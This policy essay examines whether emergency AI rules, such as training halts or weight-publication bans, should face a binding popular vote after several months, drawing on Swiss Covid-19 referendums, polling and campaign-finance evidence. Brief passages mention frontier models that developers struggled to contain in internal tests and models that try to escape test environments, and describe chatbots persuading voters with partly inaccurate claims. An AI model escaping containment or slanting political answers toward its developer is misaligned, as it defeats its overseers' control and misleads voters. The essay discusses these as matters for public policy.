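| Time until the vote | Rise in Epoch's index | Growth in the length of tasks | Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 4 points | 1.9 times | 0.04 |
| Six months | 7 points | 3.3 times | 0.08 |
| Nine months | 10.5 points | 5.9 times | 0.12 |
| One year | 14 points | 11 times | 0.16 |

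The recent rate of progress may not continue. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI's figures jumped because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate is a poor guide to the next few years. Another user, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but at different times, so the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Epoch AI also found no acceleration in one of its four measures, an index built from a coding test in which models get few attempts and no outside tools.

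These are good reasons not to predict a further acceleration, but they matter less for the ballot. Even with the slower, steady rise in Epoch's index, several new models would come out between the legislature's debate and the vote.

### Will the text still fit?

Some provisions go out of date much faster than others. A rule such as "no developer may release a frontier model that outside experts have not tested" would make as much sense after nine months as on the first day, but a list of dangerous models or a fixed benchmark score would not. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months.

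A threshold of computing power is somewhere in between. It is easy to check, but developers can get around it by training more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Davidson also reports METR's finding that the speed of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while the growth rate of its training compute did not.

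The legislature can amend the text, but under the Swiss system voters would still decide on the original. The Swiss parliament amended the Covid-19 Act 84 days after passing it, and again 91 days later. Both intervals are slightly shorter than the recent doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, so two amendments before a vote on an AI rule seem a reasonable guess. Amending much faster would be hard. The Bundesrat notes that even amending a law within the first 100 days would be very tight, because the government must first draft a bill and consult on it.

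One solution is to put an updated text on the ballot. Six months after adoption, the legislature would combine the original rule and its amendments into a single version for voters to approve or reject, so they would know what they were voting on. But opponents would not have a settled text to campaign against until three months before the vote, and legislators could use the update to add popular benefits. The model statute's ban on other subjects would limit such additions, but it might still allow a generous exemption for a popular product.

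Outdated wording is a problem for permanent laws too, but legislators can amend them without calling a new vote each time, so they have less reason to delay corrections.

### Why not vote sooner?

A shorter deadline would leave less time for the models to change, but voters would also have less evidence to judge by. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. If people voted after 100 days, perhaps no run that began under the new rule would have finished, and voters would be relying on the same predictions as the legislature.

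After a training run ends, somebody has to examine it and write a report, and the government has to print the results and send them to voters. If the run takes four months, the report one, and the booklet and campaign three, the vote could take place after eight months. Publishing the report online might save a few weeks. Nine months is therefore close to the minimum for a training rule if experience is to inform the vote.

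A rule on releasing models could produce evidence sooner than a rule on training them, because regulators would learn within weeks how long tests take. A legislature might therefore set a deadline of six months for release rules and a year for training rules. But separate deadlines would mean two campaigns, and developers would argue that their products belonged under whichever rule was about to expire.

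### Repairs and what they cost

#### A milder fallback

The design's main weakness is that a no vote takes a country from a strict rule to none. Switzerland would still have had the Epidemics Act after a no vote in 2021, but a country that rejects an AI rule may have no other law to fall back on. The legislature could include a milder rule in the same text, to apply for two years if voters reject the main one. If they rejected a halt on training, for instance, developers might still have to let outside experts test their models, but would not have to wait for the results.

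In the severe case above, suppose the fallback prevents four fifths of the harm at a fifth of the cost. The deadline's expected loss then falls from 6.9 to 3.7 units, slightly below the standing rule's 4.0. If the fallback prevents only half of the harm, the loss is 5.1 units and the standing rule is still better.

With a fallback, a no vote would not remove the whole restriction. A legislature could also make the main rule needlessly harsh so that the fallback it wanted looked like a concession. Voters might choose no more often, including when they should not, because it would be less frightening. Sahlfeld's reading of the renewal ban leaves room for a milder measure after a defeat, particularly when no other mild option exists, but the ballot paper should still state plainly what a no would leave in force.

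Letting voters decide on parts of a law separately would be more open. The Federal Council notes that citizens of Zurich, Zug, Solothurn, Basel-Landschaft and Schaffhausen can challenge part of a cantonal bill, but not part of a federal one. If federal votes worked the same way, voters could end a training halt and keep compulsory testing. This would give them a real choice, but it would break up compromises in which one party accepted testing only to get the halt.

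#### A longer wind-down

In the training-halt example, the rejected rule lapses on 1 March 2028. At the Swiss pace, an ordinary law begun the day after the vote would take effect around the end of November 2029, leaving almost 21 months without a rule.

Extending the rejected halt by six months would give companies and regulators time to plan and would shorten the gap to about 15 months. Closing the gap completely would mean keeping the halt until a few weeks before it would have ended anyway, so the vote would have almost no effect. A wind-down works better for specific obligations, such as a duty to finish safety tests on runs already under way. But a developer who won the vote would still have to comply with a rule that the public rejected.

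#### A reversed default for irreversible steps

A country could let most of an emergency rule lapse but keep its ban on irreversible steps until voters agreed to lift it. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a similar default for a much broader prohibition. The country's ban would cover only a few acts, such as publishing the weights of models above a stated level of ability. An inconclusive campaign or a missed voting date would then delay a release instead of allowing one that couldn't be undone.

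Legislators would be tempted to call every restriction they liked irreversible, so a court would have to check the list. If a ban on releasing model weights proved needless, researchers and small companies that depend on open models would be hurt most. The ban would also do little good once a foreign developer had published an equally capable model, so it could end automatically when independent testers found comparable weights freely available. That would work well if open models catch up within months, but it would reward the least cautious developer, whose release would end the ban for all the others.

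#### Thresholds that an agency can change

Letting a technical agency adjust the threshold would avoid the need for an amendment and another vote whenever training became more efficient. But the agency would need a sensible measure, and recent proposals show how hard it is to find one. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

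Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica also reports Anthropic's objections that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which is hard to align, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. An agency would therefore need several measures and the freedom to change how it weighs them.

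If an agency could change the rule's computing threshold after the vote, voters would approve the rule without knowing exactly whom it will bind, much as Swiss voters approved a Covid-19 Act that left most details to the government. The law could limit such changes, for example by barring the agency from lowering the threshold below a tenth of its original value. Tight limits would protect the voters' decision but might prove too tight within a year. Giving the agency more room would keep the rule useful, but developers would then have a strong reason to lobby it.

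#### An exception when the facts change

Voters may reject a sound rule shortly before evidence appears that would have changed their minds. The renewal ban already makes an exception if the new danger is fundamental and unforeseen, and the model statute copies it. Sahlfeld adds that parliament is completely free to act on a wholly separate danger, such as a threat to the drinking water supply. The Bundesrat would still require every condition of the original procedure, including real urgency and a majority of all members in both chambers.

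If an ordinary year's progress in AI counted as a new fact, the legislature could bring back a rejected halt within months, and the ban on renewal would be worthless. If only a disaster counted, the exception would come too late to prevent permanent harm. The original rule could instead name the abilities that would reopen the question, such as breaking into a well-defended power grid without human help, and require outside testers to confirm that a model had one of them. But the list might miss dangers that emerge after it is written, and a government that had just lost the vote would have a strong incentive to press the testers for the finding it needed.

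## Whether voters can judge an emergency AI rule

Researchers disagree about how well Swiss voters understand what they vote on. Schaub and Bühlmann (2022), in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz*, cite a 1983 study that found voters rather ignorant, a 1993 study that found them fairly competent, a 2002 study that described them as well informed, and a 2005 study that found they knew little about the problems behind the proposals. The answer depends on how much knowledge researchers demand and how they measure it, as well as on the proposal and the intensity of the campaign.

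### Knowledge and shortcuts

Pessimists can point to Swiss voters' workload. The Swiss decided on about two federal measures a year from 1874 to 1970, and have decided on 8.5 a year since then. The official booklet for June 2021, when five measures were on the ballot, ran to more than 140 pages, and few voters can have read it all. One climate law, the CO2 Act, took up 40 of those pages, with 87 articles full of technical detail.

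Optimists argue that voters don't need to understand a rule in detail, because they can follow a party or interest group whose aims they know. Arthur Lupia tested this idea in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) by surveying 339 voters in Los Angeles as they left the polls in 1988, when the California ballot had five rival insurance initiatives. People who knew few details, but knew which initiatives the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed people. People who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

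This shortcut would be less reliable for an AI rule. Californian drivers could assume that whatever insurers wanted would cost them money, but AI developers disagree with one another about regulation, and one may support a rule because it is sensible or because it burdens smaller rivals. A voter who learned that Anthropic supported a training halt and another company opposed it would still have to work out each company's reasons.

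### What the surveys after the Covid-19 votes found

After federal votes, the research institute gfs.bern surveys the electorate for the Federal Chancellery. For *VOX-Analyse November 2021* (2022), the institute drew a random sample from an official register, and people answered on paper or online in the three weeks after the vote. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (2021) used mostly the same questions, so the first two votes on the Covid-19 Act can be compared.

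| | June 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 3,057 | 3,420 |
| Found the decision fairly easy | 76% | 85% |
| Knew from the start how they would vote | 65% | 82% |
| Voted in line with their view of the arguments | 80% | 89% |
| Yes share among people with very high trust in the government | 77% | 89% |
| Yes share among people with low trust in the government | 30% | 11% |

The figures of 80 and 89 per cent are weaker evidence of competence than they look, because they measure consistency more than knowledge. To get them, gfs.bern showed people three arguments for the law and three against, then checked whether they mostly agreed with the side they had voted for. People may also adjust their opinions to fit a vote they have already cast. One of the arguments in November was that the Covid certificate created a two-class society. Among no voters, 87 per cent agreed, compared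 with 18 per cent of yes voters, but agreeing or disagreeing doesn't show whether a person knew what the law said.

Voters noticed that the dispute was about the certificate, even though the ballot question in November did not mention it. The question was so long that Schmid and Herzog wondered whether anyone would read it to the end. The claim that the certificate was the right way back to normal life divided the two sides more than any other argument for the law. Among yes voters, 94 per cent agreed with it, compared with 22 per cent of no voters. Only about half of yes voters thought endangering the financial aid was too risky, and they mentioned aid as a reason far less often than in June.

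Voters were less clear about the legal effect of their vote. About a fifth of no voters said they opposed compulsory vaccination, which the amendments did not introduce. Many wanted to get rid of the certificate, although the rules on its use within Switzerland rested mainly on another law. A similar misunderstanding is likely with AI. People angry about job losses or data centres could vote against a rule on AI training that affects neither.

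Party cues seem to have mattered, although the parties may instead have been following their voters. The Swiss People's Party recommended a no vote in November, and support among its sympathisers fell from 38 per cent in June to 30 per cent. Among supporters of the Free Democrats, support rose from 65 to 74 per cent.

Trust predicted people's votes better than party did. In November, 94 per cent of people with very high trust in the government's scientific task force voted yes, against 10 per cent of those with low trust. Relying on trusted experts is a reasonable way to decide a question about epidemiology. But if voters mainly judge the government, they can reject a good rule because the government is unpopular or approve a bad one because it is popular, which makes the vote a weak check on the governments that face the least opposition.

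Longer experience also does not seem to have brought people closer to agreement. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2023*, about 62 per cent again voted yes in the third Covid vote, on a much lower turnout, and the left and right had moved further apart. By the second Covid vote, four fifths of voters had apparently made up their minds before the campaign began, although supporters of a vote after nine months hope that people will learn from seeing the rule at work.

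More voters would probably start out undecided on an AI rule. On the same day in November 2021, the Swiss voted on a proposal to choose federal judges by lot, a subject few people had discussed before. Only 51 per cent knew from the start how they would vote, 15 per cent decided at the last moment, and a third found the decision fairly hard. Campaigns have more influence on such questions, for better or worse.

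The vote can also influence the government. Schaub and Bühlmann recall that critics in late 2021 accused the Bundesrat of delaying new measures while infections rose, to avoid annoying people before the ballot. Whether or not that was fair, an AI regulator would face the same temptation. If a popular product failed its safety tests three weeks before the vote, officials might prefer to announce the failure afterwards.

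### Evidence inside companies

During the pandemic, anyone could look up the number of infections and hospital patients, but much of the evidence about frontier AI concerns models the public has never used. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had difficulty containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

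If voters had to decide a few weeks later whether to keep a halt on training, they would know that some employees were worried, but not how many tests had gone wrong, how serious the failures were, or whether a halt would help. Trying the public models would not settle the matter, because those might behave well even if the internal ones did not. Governments also keep relevant information secret. The US testing framework, for example, is unpublished.

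Outside assessors working inside the companies could provide some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR and the safety lab Apollo Research. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

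Before a vote, an assessor could publish how many times a model tried to escape its test environment, how often it succeeded, whether the company noticed, and whether a fix worked when retested. This information would help voters without revealing how the model escaped, and it would be of little use to an attacker. The assessor could also state whether the proposed rule would have covered the model.

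The two agreements would not guarantee such a report in time for a vote. A six-week delay, which hardly matters in ordinary research, could keep the most important finding from the public until after the decision. A limited scope could also exclude the model that prompted the rule. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so a country that wanted to rely on them for a binding vote would have to write them into law.

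### When nothing happens

Voters would face a harder problem even with full access. If an emergency rule works, the harm it was meant to prevent does not occur, and voters see only the burdens it imposed.

A voter can learn little about whether a danger is real from nine months without a disaster. Suppose a voter thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real, and that a real danger would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year if no rule were in force. Nine months with no rule and no disaster should then lower the voter's estimate only to 49.6 per cent. With a yearly chance of 20 per cent, the estimate should fall to 45.8 per cent. But if a fully effective rule was in force during those months, it would have prevented a disaster even if the danger was real, so the voter learns nothing from the absence of one.

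Many people will take a year without accidents as a sign that the rule was unnecessary. A developer can truthfully say that the rule delayed a product by five months and that nobody was hurt, while the government can only answer with a prediction. Failures in tests are therefore more useful evidence than the number of accidents. Countries without a similar rule also offer a rough comparison, but an accident there would provide evidence only after people were harmed, and a year without one would prove little about a rare danger.

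### What polls about AI can predict

American polls show wide concern about AI. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 US adults by internet and telephone. They found that 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, a view held by 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other options were "about right", chosen by 27 per cent, and "too slow", chosen by 8 per cent (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

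The result does not seem to depend much on which answers people are offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also let people answer "not sure". In it, 63 per cent said too quickly, only 19 per cent said the pace was about right, and 16 per cent were not sure. Without the "not sure" option, uncertain people had perhaps chosen the middle answer.

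Wording matters more when a poll asks about feelings. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52 per cent were "more concerned than excited", 9 per cent were "more excited than concerned", and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared this poll with four other high-quality surveys. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. A ballot paper doesn't offer one, so a campaign about an AI rule would largely be an attempt to win over the 37 per cent.

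None of these questions mentions a law or its drawbacks. People can want slower AI in general and still object when a rule delays a tool they use at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found both attitudes among Americans. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Adults who gave both aims that rating would have to choose between them if they conflicted.

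The Swiss votes of June 2021 show how far support can fall once a campaign makes people think about costs. A gfs.bern poll of nearly 23,000 voters in May, reported by Shields, in *Swiss voters set to back COVID-19 law, crackdown on pesticides*, can be set beside the results:

| Measure | Support in the May poll | Yes share on 13 June |
|---|---|---|
| More police powers against terrorism | About 67% | 56.6% |
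| CO2 Act | About 60% | 48.4% |
| Ban on synthetic pesticides | 55% | 39.4% |

The CO2 Act still had majority support on 22 May, according to gfs.bern's *2nd SRG trend survey on federal referendum of 13 June 2021* (2021). Opponents argued that it would make petrol, heating oil and flights more expensive. In the survey after the vote, 46 per cent of those who had rejected the law agreed with the argument for more determined action against climate change. Their reasons for voting no were mostly financial. The pesticide initiatives had also brought many rural voters to the polls, and they tended to oppose the climate law as well.

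If an AI rule started with the 64 per cent from the AP-NORC poll and lost as much support as these three measures did, it would finish with between 48 and 54 per cent. This is a rough guess from three votes in one country. It may be too low, because none of the three measures was already in force, so voting yes meant accepting new costs, whereas voting yes to an urgent law keeps things as they are. It may also be too high, because the poll's respondents were not asked whether they would support a rule.

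Opinion about AI also changes within the period that such a vote would cover. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Public opinion in other countries might start from a very different position, since more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

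American voters would also lack the party cues that the Swiss had in 2021. According to Labow, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. This could make it easier for anyone who can reach voters directly to sway them, including the companies that the rule would restrict.

### Money in the campaign

AI companies and investors have been building political organisations since 2025. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. It prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry would therefore fund both sides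 of a campaign on an emergency AI rule, though probably not equally.

These organisations mainly try to influence elections. In a referendum, companies could campaign on the rule itself, and they would have a strong reason to. If a training halt cost a developer $1 billion a year and had two years left to run, a $100 million campaign would be worth the money if it raised the chance of a no vote by more than 5 percentage points.

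Companies in California have spent heavily on ballot campaigns when a law threatened their business. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. Their opponents had about a tenth as much, and nearly 59 per cent voted yes. But in the insurance vote that Lupia studied, insurers spent more than $60 million and lost. Voters passed the one initiative that consumer advocates had put forward to cut insurance rates.

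Campaign spending probably matters most when voters learn something new from it. Most Californians already had an opinion about their insurance bill, but few people have one about a computing threshold. An advertisement linking the threshold to more expensive software or delayed medicines might be the first thing they hear about it. In Switzerland, the CO2 Act drew more newspaper advertising than all but one other measure since 2013, according to an analysis by the voting database Swissvotes, cited by gfs.bern. The Covid-19 Act, which was already familiar to voters, drew less.

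### Chatbots as campaigners

An AI developer can use its own product to talk to voters, which insurers could not do. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how persuasive such conversations are.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement before and after. Across the conditions, opinions moved by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly two fifths of the effect remained a month later. Conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages.

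Tailoring arguments to individuals made little difference. Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts or apparent facts. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage could move opinion by about 16 points, but nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

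*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) reports experiments on how conversations with AI models affected voters in real elections. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, a small shift but larger than the usual effect of television advertising. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. The paper also reports large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. That measure is closer to a vote on an AI rule because party loyalty gave voters less guidance.

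These experiments probably overstate what a campaign could do, because the participants had agreed to talk to a model. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Suppose all of them talked to a chatbot that argued against an AI rule and moved them by 9 points, and two fifths of that effect lasted until the vote. If each point on the scale were worth one percentage point of votes, which is a rough assumption, the overall shift would be about 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close vote.

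The effect could grow as more people ask chatbots for advice. Even without a deliberate campaign, a developer might train its model to describe regulation in a way that its own staff find balanced, and millions of people would then hear the company's view of a law that restricts the company. The developer's opponents could run their own persuasive models, but they would have to find an audience for them.

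Facts persuade people, which is partly good, because a chatbot's patient explanation of a computing threshold might leave a voter better informed than a poster would. But a chatbot's answers are hard to check when the subject is secret. Ordinary voters could not verify a chatbot's claim that a dangerous flaw had been repaired, and journalists might not be able to either.

### What could help voters

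#### An official booklet

Most Swiss voters use the official booklet. In both surveys of 2021, about 83 or 84 per cent had consulted it, as many as had read newspaper articles, and they used it more intensively than any other source. Even among opponents of the Covid-19 Act in November, 79 per cent had looked at it, while 47 per cent of opponents and 32 per cent of supporters had used social media.

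An AI booklet would reach people who distrust the government, but they might not believe it. In Switzerland the government writes the booklet and leaves space for the opponents' arguments. For an emergency AI rule, the independent reviewer who had seen the secret evidence should also have a page that neither side could edit. The booklet should be a few pages long rather than 140, and it should state what a no vote would leave in force, because the Covid votes suggest that people easily get this wrong.

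#### Duties to publish

The law could require embedded assessors to report at least eight weeks before the vote. A company could remove details that would help an attacker, but it could not remove the assessors' conclusion or delay it beyond that date. If the company and the assessors disagreed about a redaction, the independent reviewer would decide within a week, so that the company could not use the dispute to delay the report.

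Companies should also have to disclose their campaign spending before the vote, while voters can still use the information. Developers could have to publish any special instructions their chatbots receive about the vote and let outsiders test the answers. Banning chatbots from discussing the vote would be simpler, but it would deprive people of a convenient way to ask what the rule means. Outside tests would catch crude bias more easily than a slight preference learned in training.

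These duties would mainly help journalists, campaigners and parties, who read such reports and pass on the results. That is still worthwhile if voters rely on shortcuts, because the quality of those shortcuts depends on how well informed these groups are.

#### A citizens' panel

A panel of ordinary citizens could give voters the cue that American parties currently do not. Oregon has tried this since 2010 with its Citizens' Initiative Review. About 20 randomly chosen voters spend several days hearing both sides of a ballot measure and questioning experts, then write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. The Swiss town of Sion ran a similar trial in 2019, when 20 residents studied a federal initiative on affordable housing and sent a report to the town's voters.

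For an AI rule, the panel could also question the embedded assessors and the independent reviewer in private. Like a jury, its members would have to decide whether the experts' answers made sense and whether the government had exaggerated. They would not need to understand the mathematics of training a model to do this. In the example with a vote on 28 November 2027, the government reports on 1 September, so the panel could meet later that month and publish its statement in early October. Swiss voters receive their ballot papers three to four weeks before a vote, so the statement would arrive in time.

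The selection of experts would be the weak point, since a panel that heard only from the industry, or only from its critics, would reach a predictable result. Each side should therefore choose some of the experts. Panel members would also need protection from lobbying, because a company could identify and lobby twenty members more easily than it could persuade millions of voters.

Voters also might not follow the panel. In its first year, Oregon's panel opposed a measure on longer minimum prison sentences by 21 votes to 3, but 57 per cent of voters approved it.

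## Which countries could hold such a vote, and who would be left out

Switzerland can hold a binding national vote on an AI rule, but no frontier AI company has its headquarters there. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither country has ever held a national referendum. A country that copied the Swiss rule would also need a new test for when a vote is compulsory, because the Swiss test, whether a law has "no constitutional basis", means something different almost everywhere else.

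### What the Swiss test would mean elsewhere

When Swiss voters approve an urgent act that has no constitutional basis, they give the federation the missing power only until the act expires. They may approve a temporary power that they would not make permanent. The people and the cantons approved the urgent economic decrees of 1972 and 1973, but a permanent constitutional article on economic policy failed in March 1975 because the cantons split evenly, even though it won 52.8 per cent of the vote.

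Swiss voters can approve an urgent law that departs from the constitution because they also vote on constitutional amendments. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and the legislatures of three quarters of the states. In Germany, it needs two thirds of both chambers. National voters have no direct part in either procedure, so their approval cannot make an unconstitutional statute valid. In 1994, for example, 59 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 187, which would have denied many public services to immigrants without legal status, but federal courts blocked most of it.

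Germany also divides legislative powers between the federation and its states, so a German legislature can pass a law that it has no power to pass. Swiss voters can cure that defect, but in Germany a court decides whether the law stands. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court voided Berlin's rent cap because the state had no power to pass it, and a vote of Berliners in favour of the cap would not have saved it.

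Britain would also need its own definition of an urgent law, such as one passed within 60 days of its introduction. In Switzerland, an urgent law is one that takes effect without waiting out the 100 days for collecting signatures. British law has no such waiting period, so any act can take effect as soon as Parliament has passed it.

Even in Switzerland, an AI rule might not trigger the compulsory vote. Article 95 of the constitution lets the federation legislate on professional activities in the private sector, which probably includes training AI models for profit. The Federal Office of Justice's analysis of AI law, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), explains that whether the federation or the cantons have power depends on the subject. For instance, the federation can base data protection rules for companies on Article 95 and two other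 articles, while education belongs mostly to the cantons. A safety rule for private developers would therefore probably have a constitutional basis, and voters would decide on it only if opponents collected 50,000 signatures.

A rule that also bound cantonal universities might lack a constitutional basis. A rule that favoured one developer over its rivals might also lack one, because Article 94(4) allows measures "designed to restrain competition" only if the constitution provides for them or they are based on old cantonal monopolies.

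### Other ways to trigger a vote

The model statute sends every emergency AI rule to the voters. This is simple, but a minor duty to report incidents would then need a national ballot. A country could instead require a vote only if a rule lasted more than a year and met one of three tests:

- **Powers:** the rule goes beyond what regulators may order under ordinary law.
- **Rights:** the rule restricts a right on a short list, such as freedom of research or expression.
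- **Measures:** the rule appears on a list of strong measures, such as halting training, blocking a release or banning the publication of model weights.

Suppose the country's ordinary AI law lets a regulator demand incident reports and safety tests, but nothing more:

| Emergency rule | Powers test | Rights test | Measures test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | No vote | No vote | No vote |
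| Outside tests before release | No vote | Disputed | No vote |
| Halt on large training runs | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Ban on publishing weights | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Ban on hospitals using a certain model | Vote | No vote | No vote |

The powers test is closest to the Swiss one, but a legislature could get around it by first passing a broad ordinary law that let the regulator do almost anything. The test would also lead to legal arguments like those over Lutnick's letter of June 2026. Under the rights test, people would argue over whether model weights count as speech, as Americans did over encryption software in the 1990s. Adding economic freedom to the list of rights would cause more disputes, since nearly every regulation restricts it.

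The measures test seems best because developers and legislators could usually tell in advance whether a vote was due. But a legislature could choose an unlisted measure, such as a limit on electricity for data centres. The drafters could reduce this risk by extending the list to any measure with comparable effect, and could leave disputes to the courts.

None of these tests would give a government new powers, because the rule would already have to be constitutional and the vote would decide only whether it continued.

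### Where the developers are

| Place | National or statewide votes today | What a binding vote would need |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None at national level | Probably a constitutional amendment |
| California | Frequent, but no referendum on urgency statutes | An amendment to the state constitution |
| United Kingdom | Occasional, each under its own act | An ordinary act of Parliament |
| European Union | None across the Union | A treaty change that every member state ratifies |
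| China | None | A new constitutional procedure, and freedom to campaign against the government |

#### United States

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The country came closest to a national referendum in January 1938, when the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against taking up the Ludlow Amendment. The amendment would have required a popular vote before Congress could declare war, except after an invasion. Opponents argued that a country in danger could not wait for a vote. A vote held after an emergency rule takes effect would avoid that objection, but it might still be unconstitutional.

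Congress may be able to avoid a constitutional amendment. A 1935 law let the government require inspection at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), reasoning that Congress had set a condition for its own rule rather than handed its power to the growers. Congress could try the same argument for an AI law that would expire unless a national majority approved it. However, no court has considered such a vote by the whole electorate, and an AI developer would challenge the result. It would be safer to have the law expire after a year, hold an advisory vote like the one Frazier proposes, and let Congress decide whether to renew it.

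#### California

California is the best match between developers and voters, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and its citizens regularly vote on state laws. But unlike Switzerland, California exempts urgent laws from referendums. According to the California Secretary of State, voters can approve or reject statutes by referendum "with the exception of urgency statutes". Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, urgency statutes take effect as soon as they are enacted.

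In California, an urgent law must be necessary for the immediate protection of public peace, health or safety. It needs the votes of two thirds of the members of each house, or 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. If the state halted AI training this way, opponents could not demand a referendum at any point. They would have to write an initiative to repeal the law and collect signatures for it.

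The exemption makes sense because a successful petition for a referendum suspends an ordinary Californian law until the vote. The state banned most flavoured tobacco in August 2020, for example, but tobacco companies paid for a petition, and the ban did not take effect until voters had approved it in November 2022. AI developers could delay an ordinary safety law in the same way. California must therefore either let opponents suspend a law or deny them a referendum on it. The Swiss rule avoids this choice by keeping an urgent act in force until people have voted.

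Timing would also be a difficulty, because since 2011 California referendums have appeared only on general election ballots, which come every two years. If a halt began on 1 March 2027, the next such ballot would be in November 2028, more than 20 months later. But the state can vote sooner if it calls a special election. In August 2025 the legislature put new congressional districts on the ballot, and Californians voted on them 75 days later.

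California's courts can consider whether a law is urgent. In *Stockburger v. Riley* (1938), the California Supreme Court considered whether a 1937 act on state lands was an urgency measure and so exempt from a referendum. Swiss courts have much less room to do this under Article 190 of the Swiss constitution. Congress could still override a Californian rule even if the state's voters had approved it.

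#### United Kingdom

Britain could adopt the Swiss procedure most easily, though the Swiss criterion of "no constitutional basis" would have no meaning there because Parliament has no fixed list of powers. An act of Parliament set up each of Britain's three national referendums. The 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was advisory, but the act that set up the 2011 vote on the electoral system required ministers to bring in the new system if voters approved it. Parliament could pass an emergency AI law that expires after a year unless voters have approved it.

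A year would be long enough, since Britain's 2011 vote took place 78 days after its act became law. However, a later act could cancel the vote, or restore the rule after voters rejected it, because one Parliament cannot bind the next. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British vote would directly affect one of the leading developers. But Britain has no AI bill to attach such a vote to. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, indicated that international principles should come first.

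#### European Union and China

Like the Swiss federal government, the European Union may act only where its member states have given it power. Its Court of Justice enforces this limit, and in 2000 it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the treaties did not give the Union power to pass it. If the Union needs a power that the treaties lack to reach one of its aims, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the member governments supply it by unanimous vote, with the European Parliament's consent. In Switzerland, the people and cantons make that decision. A million EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law, but they cannot force a vote on one.

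A European decision would still affect foreign developers, because few would want to give up a market of about 450 million people. A vote that ended a rule could affect Californian companies almost as much as European ones.

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make national laws, and the Communist Party controls both. Adding a referendum would by itself do little to improve the rules, because a government that controls the media and bans opposition parties has little reason to fear losing a vote.

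#### Countries that fit but have few developers

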